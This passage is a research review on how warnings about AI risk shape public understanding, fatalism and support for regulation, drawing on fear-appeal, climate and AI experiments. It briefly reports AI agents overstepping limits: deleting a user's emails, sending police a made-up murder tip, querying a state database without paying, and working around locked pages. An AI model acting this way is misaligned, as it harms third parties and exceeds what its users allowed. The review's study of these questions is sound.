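Participants' comments suggest that some learned from the satellite stories and others didn't. Several noticed for the first time how much they relied on satellites, for example when paying by card. But about one in six of the substantive complaints was that the story showed personal disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how better policy could prevent it. Other participants found the events too extreme, including one who called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

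A story about an AI agent that empties someone's inbox would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. It could show the writer what an agent can reach with their passwords, but to learn why the agent deleted the messages, they would also need to read that its user had asked for zero unread emails.

### "Thinks", "wants" and "schemes"

Most of the convenient verbs for explaining AI misbehavior, such as "want", are ones we normally use for people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dangers of describing AI in human terms, but also describes why it can be useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. A chess player who thinks "it wants my queen" will usually predict a program's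 next move better than one who tries to follow its code. Similarly, someone who thinks an agent "wants to finish the task" will expect it to look for a way around a locked page.

People read more into "wants" than a prediction requires, because in their own lives wanting comes with feelings, grudges and a wish to survive. People also see minds very readily. In a classic experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, viewers of a short animation of moving triangles and circles saw pursuit, conflict and fear. One theory is that this habit helped our ancestors survive, since missing a real predator is much more dangerous than being startled by a bush. A reader who learns that an agent "schemed" may therefore picture a conscious enemy and expect it to attack even when attacking wouldn't help with its task.

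Describing AI in ordinary human terms seems to matter less than critics fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced that phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible for AI's harms, whether humans could lose control, and whether AI would replace workers, among other topics.

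Hou and colleagues analyzed answers from 815 people using Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for both kinds of technology, the results supported little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the results on losing control were inconclusive.

Another group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so one reading session can change opinions. They also described a chatbot in more human-like terms afterward. The articles differed from the neutral texts in tone as well as content, but the comparison suggests that a text's claims about AI matter more than whether it uses words like "think".

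Hou and colleagues tested everyday words in neutral explanations. Accusatory words such as "lies" and "schemes" could have a larger effect in a story about misbehavior. Participants also read for only one session, so the study doesn't measure the effect of seeing headlines for years.

A whole message that presents AI as human-like does change beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines with inner workings, tools for particular jobs, or companions. People then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose for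 both emotional and cognitive capacities.

The machine video didn't lower these ratings compared with no video. It did make people feel more positive about language models, so explaining how a technology works doesn't have to frighten people.

In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, 604 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system, Theta. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta said that people could scuba dive at a sunken city and then that the area had banned diving. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on contradictory answers. This is better evidence of understanding than any rating, because people had to apply what they had learned to new questions.

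A writer can keep much of the predictive value of "wants" without suggesting that the agent has a mind. For example, "The agent acts as if finishing the task were all that mattered" gives readers a goal they can use to predict what the agent will do, and limits that goal to the task. This wording is longer than "the agent schemed", and researchers would need to test whether readers infer the right limits from it.

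### One incident explained three ways

We use the false tip to the Philadelphia police to show how much an explanation lets a reader predict. We wrote the three versions below as illustrations, and no researcher has tested them on readers.

- **Malfunction:** "A fault in the test software let the AI send a form that it should have blocked. Engineers have now fixed it."
- **Malice:** "The AI wanted to mislead the police, so it made up a tip about a murder."
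- **Training:** "Training had rewarded the AI for finishing tasks. Its task led to a form for tips, so it made one up and sent it. It didn't need to want to fool anyone."

All three take a few seconds to read, and a reader could agree with any of them. The differences appear when the reader has to predict what an agent will do next.

| New case | Malfunction | Malice | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
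| The agent can no longer send forms, but its task needs data behind a fee | No trouble | No clear prediction | It may look for a way to get the data without paying |
| The agent could embarrass the police, but this wouldn't help with its task | No trouble | It does so | It leaves the police alone |
| The developer starts to reward agents for stopping to ask permission | No change | No change, or the agent pretends to comply | Fewer incidents |
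| The developer switches to a more capable model, trained in the same way | Fewer incidents | Worse incidents | Possibly more workarounds |

The first case resembles Claude Mythos 5's unpaid query of a state agency's database. A reader who had learned only about the faulty form would not have expected it, and one who believed the model was malicious might have expected some trouble but would have had no reason to expect this.

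The last case is a poor test because people who think AI is malicious and people who read the training explanation would both expect a more capable model to cause more trouble. A reader could therefore answer correctly out of fear, without understanding anything. The second and third cases are better tests because the two explanations lead to different answers.

The training explanation also looks more certain here than it is. Poor judgment could have produced the same tip, so a leaflet about this incident should call the training explanation probable. The agent that ran to the coin's old position is a better example for a first lesson, because researchers moved the coin themselves and could see what the agent had learned.

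### Testing predictions instead of agreement

To test whether a text has improved readers' understanding, researchers should describe cases it didn't cover and ask what the AI system will do and why. The usual question is whether people agree that AI systems can pursue unintended goals, but readers can agree because they remember the sentence, even if they haven't understood it.

Some of the cases must end without trouble. Suppose a test has eight cases and the agent misbehaves in four of them. A reader who has become frightened of AI might predict trouble in all eight and so identify every real failure. A simple score corrects for this:

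score = share of the troubled cases in which the reader predicts trouble − share of the harmless cases in which the reader predicts trouble

The frightened reader, who expects trouble in every case, scores 4/4 − 4/4 = 0, the same as someone who never expects it. A reader who expects trouble in three of the four troubled cases and one of the four harmless ones scores 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. Ranking readers by their ratings of concern would put the frightened reader first.

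A suitable trial would randomly assign people to read one of four texts: an explanation of how training can go wrong, the same explanation with a refutation of the belief in a conscious enemy, a warning that gives no cause, or a text on another subject. Researchers would need about 115 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations between two groups, which is the average benefit of refutation texts. Field's reading experiment had about 22 people per text. The researchers should repeat the test with new cases about a month later, since the high school students who learned the mechanism without climate statistics had lost about two-thirds of their gain by then.

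The answers should be based on what AI systems have done rather than what specialists expect. Unlike climate researchers, who can't run experiments on a whole planet, AI researchers can check a reader's prediction by putting an agent in each case a hundred times, in a closed test environment, and counting how often it misbehaves.

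## Do warnings produce fatalism, dismissal or action?

A reader can learn to predict what an AI agent will do and still decide that nobody can stop it, or become so frightened that they avoid thinking about it. Psychologists have studied reactions like these since the 1950s, mostly through fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to persuade people to act on it. Nearly all of that research is about health, with some on climate change and very little on AI.

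### When fear leads to action

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, introduced the extended parallel process model in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Earlier theories could explain why frightening messages often worked, but not why some backfired.

According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), people judge a warning in two steps. They first consider how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the warning. If it worries them, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

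| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Predicted reaction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | None | "Skin cancer isn't my problem" |
| High | High | People control the danger | They wear sunscreen |
| High | Low | People control their fear | They refuse to think about skin cancer |

People can control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the message is manipulative. Witte uses the term "critical point" for the level of threat at which these responses take over. Someone with moderate confidence in a remedy becomes more willing to act as the threat grows, but gives up once the threat seems too big for the remedy. So a campaigner who keeps describing worse outcomes without giving people more reason to trust the remedy could lose those who were about to act.

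The model implies that people dismiss warnings for two different reasons. Some call AI takeover "science fiction" because the threat never seemed real to them, and others because it seemed real and unbearable. The first group needs a clearer warning, while the second needs a remedy. Researchers can't distinguish the two groups from a survey that records only the phrase.

Research on radon shows how easy it is to misdiagnose why people don't act on a warning. According to Witte, Americans responded weakly to radon warnings because they perceived little threat, assuming that their own houses had less of the gas than average. The mental models researchers found householders with a problem of low efficacy, who thought the contamination was permanent. Each explanation may be true of some householders.

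The model is hard to test because threat and efficacy have no common unit. After any failed campaign, someone can say that the threat must have outweighed the efficacy. To test the model, researchers would need to measure both before a campaign and predict who will give up.

Witte's model is also designed mainly for dangers that people can reduce by themselves. Witte lists angry protests by people living next to a nuclear reactor, along with denial, as ways of controlling fear. But most people can do little about a company's AI training except through politics, so a protest may be their most direct way of addressing the danger. Anyone who applies the model to AI has to decide in advance which actions count as addressing the danger.

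### What health campaigns show

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or with no message. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations toward what the messages recommended. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message was more in line with its recommendation than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

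*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) later analyzed 158 comparisons, measuring only intentions and behavior. The two reviews share many experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The later review added a distinction between statements that a response works and statements that people are able to carry it out.

| Type of fear appeal | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
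|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Includes an efficacy statement of either kind | 0.43 | – |
| Includes neither | 0.21 | – |
| Says that the response works | – | 0.35 |
| Doesn't mention whether it works | – | 0.18 |
| Casts doubt on whether it works | – | 0.23 |
| Says that people can do it | – | 0.29 |
| Doesn't mention whether they can | – | 0.31 |
| Says that it is hard to do | – | 0.09 |
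| Concerns the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.06 |

These results support the milder half of Witte's theory. Warnings had more effect when they came with a remedy, but those without one still helped on average. Leaving out the remedy is a weak test of whether warnings backfire, because people rely on what they already believe, and most smokers know that quitting would help. The messages that cast doubt on the remedy are a better test, and they didn't backfire on average either.

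Some individual experiments fit the theory better. In one that both reviews include, Smerecnik and Ruiter told some people that condoms prevent HIV infection and others that infection is possible even with a condom. The frightening version of the message raised intentions by 0.76 standard deviations among people told that condoms prevent infection and lowered them by 0.19 among the others, though each comparison had only about 30 people. Wong and Cappella ran a larger experiment, with 555 people, and found that the effect of fear was 0.81 with high efficacy and almost exactly zero with low efficacy. This suggests that doubt about a remedy can cancel the benefit of fear without reversing it.

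*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), an older review, found that frightening messages can also prompt defensive avoidance. This doesn't contradict the later results, because they cover whether people accepted the recommendation, not whether they avoided the subject. A smoker can plan to quit and still change the channel when the next warning comes on.

According to Bigsby and Albarracín, it helps to say that the recommended response works, but telling people they are capable of it adds nothing. The evidence for this is weak. Most experiments include both statements or neither, so most of the evidence comes from comparing experiments on different topics, and the topics could explain the difference. Only one experiment in their collection, a 1987 study of exercise, varied the two statements separately. Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures for that study show the largest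 effect of fear, 1.42, among people who read neither statement, though with 40 people per comparison this may be chance.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also checked whether very frightening messages backfire. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, they did about as well as moderately frightening ones (−0.05, with a plausible range from −0.34 to 0.24). The lack of a clear backfire is somewhat reassuring for people who speak bluntly, but there is also no sign that a more horrifying description persuades more people.

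Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to argue that talk of extinction makes people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues' review also tested three of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death, and the data supported none of them. One result was in the predicted direction. When a message asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning, the average effect was −0.11 if it mentioned death and 0.48 if it didn't. However, the second figure comes from only six samples, and the plausible ranges overlap. None of these campaigns warned that everyone would die at once, which is very different from one person dying of skin cancer.

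The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI and the least certain. About 80 percent of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health. The effect was 0.55 for cancer and only 0.06 for the environment, perhaps because a person can get screened for cancer but can't stop global warming alone. Tannenbaum and colleagues' higher figure for the environment and society comes from 13 samples, and its plausible range is 0.02 to 0.45.

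Frightening messages also worked better when they recommended something people do once (0.43), such as getting vaccinated, than something they must keep doing (0.21). If the same is true of AI, a warning may persuade people to sign a petition more easily than to campaign for years.

### Gloom about the climate

Climate researchers have found stronger signs that dire messages can backfire. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave people an article about global warming that ended with either devastating consequences or possible solutions. People who strongly believed that the world is fair became more skeptical of global warming after reading the dire ending. Feinberg and Willer suggest that a catastrophe for innocent children contradicts the belief that people get what they deserve, so some readers reject the science to keep that belief.

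Unlike in Witte's account, dismissal here depends on what readers already think about justice. The remedy is similar, since the hopeful ending avoided the problem. But each of the two experiments had fewer than 100 participants, which is little evidence on which to base advice to campaigners.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 short exercises in a far larger sample of 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious number-spotting task that paid for planting trees. Gloomy information meant to cause negative emotions raised sharing by 12.1 percent, more than any other exercise, but lowered effort on the tree-planting task.

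None of the 11 exercises increased that effort, and several reduced it. The reason is unclear. People who read the gloomy material may have felt that a few trees were pointless, or the extra exercise may have left them with less patience for a boring task. Either way, an organization that judges its AI warnings by how often people share them could be choosing messages that make people less willing to do anything harder.

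Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, looked for exercises without this drawback. They randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to none. Some people imagined a bad future that might follow from inaction, some imagined a good future that might follow from action, and others learned how much different personal choices reduce emissions. Sinclair and colleagues report finding approaches that encouraged both sharing and action without backfiring, though the study mostly measured what people intended to do.

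They also note that people tend to favor recycling over flying less, though flying less does more for the climate. These people do act, but they put their effort into the less effective option. The AI equivalent might be politely telling an agent to behave when limiting its permissions would do more.

### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles about AI

The closest AI equivalent to these experiments is a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

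| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher after all three than with no article; no significant difference among the three |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Largest increase after the fearful article |
| Plans to read or talk about AI risk | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles than with no article |

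The fearful article did not produce the denial that one might expect from Witte's model. On a seven-point scale, its readers were a third as likely as people who read nothing to call the risk "extremely low", and 9 percent of them called it "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of those who read nothing. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that last difference is about 4 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Readers also planned to find out more about the subject, whereas people who are controlling their fear should want to avoid it.

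In one sign of resistance, people found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk. They may have been starting to feel manipulated, or they may have been responding reasonably to an article that left out every attempt to solve the problem.

Support for regulation was highest after the hopeful article, though its lead over the other two could be chance. Roniger's analysis suggests that fear increased support for regulation, and that the hopeful article made up for causing less fear by being more credible and making regulation seem more effective. The best emotion for a campaigner to evoke depends on the policy, however, because feeling hopeful reduced support for a pause. Someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want them to stop.

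The most surprising result is that the mixed article didn't clearly beat the other two on any outcome, even though it combined a threat with a response, as Witte recommends. The reason may be that it spent less space on each half, or that describing other people's research doesn't give readers a response they can support.

Roniger calls the study "highly imperfect" and asks readers to interpret it with caution. It tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and Roniger had trouble choosing the right statistical analyses. Each emotion had only one article, so a difference could come from an example or a phrase rather than the emotion. Roniger assigned the articles but not the feelings, so the explanations that involve feelings are weaker than the comparisons between articles. For example, people who already favored regulation may have been more easily frightened. Everyone answered right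 after reading, so the study didn't measure whether the fear or the good intentions lasted.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other concerns?

Warnings could also do harm by drawing concern away from problems that AI already causes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. As they describe it, critics say that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence over policy, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for problems that may never arise. Meanwhile, the critics argue, biased algorithms and invasions of privacy go unaddressed.

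Hoes and Gilardi tested this argument as it applies to ordinary people's worries. In three experiments in 2024, participants read either no headlines or five news headlines with opening lines, all on one subject: extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

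Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of present harms were less consistent.

| Rating of present harms after extinction headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
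| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Judging by the published p-values, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on either ten-point rating is unlikely in that experiment. Several of the increases also lose significance after the correction, so they don't establish that extinction stories make people more worried about present harms.

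People in all groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. This supports critics of the Distraction Argument in one respect, since a few headlines evidently don't change people's priorities. But five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

The experiments also don't test what happens in companies or parliaments, which is what most of the Distraction Argument is about. Freire and colleagues note that the results don't settle whether extinction stories affect the political agenda, funding and the attention of regulators. Swoboda and colleagues examine some of these claims and find the evidence weak. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction.

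### Nobody has counted the fatalists

No published experiment appears to have measured whether warnings about AI make people fatalistic. To detect fatalism, researchers would have to ask the same people both how likely harm is and whether effort could reduce it.

Roniger came closest by asking how effective regulation would be. In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how they felt about AI and how powerful they thought it was, but their article covers neither question. Earlier British research found that people felt they had no control over how AI develops, but it did not test whether a warning caused this feeling.

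Separate averages for the two questions would not show how many readers are fatalists. In an invented example, 40 of 100 readers think serious harm is very likely, and 20 of those 40 are fatalists who think nothing would prevent it. A warning then persuades 20 more readers that serious harm is very likely, without changing anyone's opinion of the remedies. If half of these 20 already thought remedies were useless, there are now 30 fatalists, and the number who think harm is very likely but preventable has also risen from 20 to 30.

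So a warning can produce both more fatalists and more potential supporters, and both sides of the argument about blunt messages could cite that result as proof. If the message had also convinced half of the 30 fatalists that a remedy would work, there would be 15 fatalists and 45 potential supporters. A researcher who measured only concern would see no difference between the messages with and without the remedy.

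The experiments on AI also took place before the incidents of 2026. Seventy-three percent of Americans now say they are concerned about human survival, so there are fewer people whom a new warning could newly alarm. Including information about remedies may therefore matter more now than it did for Roniger's readers.

Researchers could also ask how hopeless people feel, because someone who answers "nothing would help" may be in despair or may have calmly concluded that no government will act. They could then contact the same people again a month later. If people had moved from "nothing would help" to "it won't happen", that would be some evidence that fatalism turns into dismissal, as Witte's theory suggests.

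### Giving the cause and a remedy together

Health research suggests that a warning should include a way to respond to the danger, and research on explanations suggests that it should include the danger's cause. Including both may work better, because people can judge a remedy only if they know what it is supposed to change. Someone who knows that radon seeps into a house from the soil can see why a fan would help. But a person who thinks AI agents are malicious has little reason to believe that a change in training would stop them.

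A short message about agents might say:

> Developers train AI agents by rewarding finished tasks, so an agent may finish a task it should have left alone. Developers can also reward it for stopping to ask. A law could require outside inspectors to check that developers do this, and you can ask your representative to support such a law.

We wrote this as an illustration, and nobody has tested it. Each remedy addresses something in the first sentence. The last sentence gives readers something to do, though Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that convincing people an action would work is more important than telling them they can take it.

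That second task is harder in politics than in health. A fan lowers the radon in one house whatever the neighbors do, but one letter to a politician will almost never decide whether a law passes. A reader might accept that inspections would work and that writing is easy, and still see no point in writing. Neither of the usual efficacy statements addresses this doubt, so the message would also have to explain how many people's efforts add up, perhaps with an example of a law that passed after public pressure.

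The remedy also has to work. Doctors can say with confidence that condoms greatly reduce the risk of HIV, but specialists disagree about whether rules such as inspections would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. A writer can honestly say that developers can reward agents for stopping, and that limiting an agent's access limits the damage it can do. Promising more would spare readers some fear but would misinform them.

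Reassurance can make people worry too little even when it is true. Of Roniger's three articles, the hopeful one raised perceived risk least, and some participants in the FrameWorks research stopped worrying about a takeover once they read that AI isn't conscious. Writers who tell readers that developers can fix the problem should therefore also tell them whether developers have fixed it.

Researchers could test the combination by randomly assigning people to read a warning alone, with the cause, with a remedy, or with both. In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, the gap between messages that said the recommended response works and messages that didn't mention this was 0.17 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,100 people in total, with the half who read about a remedy compared to the half who didn't. Testing whether explaining the cause makes the remedy more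 convincing would take several times as many.

Until someone runs such a trial, much of the advice about frightening people with AI depends on analogy with climate and health research. The fall in effort after gloomy messages and Feinberg and Willer's result on disbelief both come from climate research. The claim that fear without a remedy leads to avoidance comes mainly from health research, and Roniger's readers showed little sign of avoidance. There is some direct evidence that AI warnings raise perceived risk and support for regulation, at least for a few minutes, and that people who believe in a remedy tend to support regulation more. There is no direct evidence yet, from AI or from the health and climate experiments described here, that explaining the cause makes people trust the remedy.
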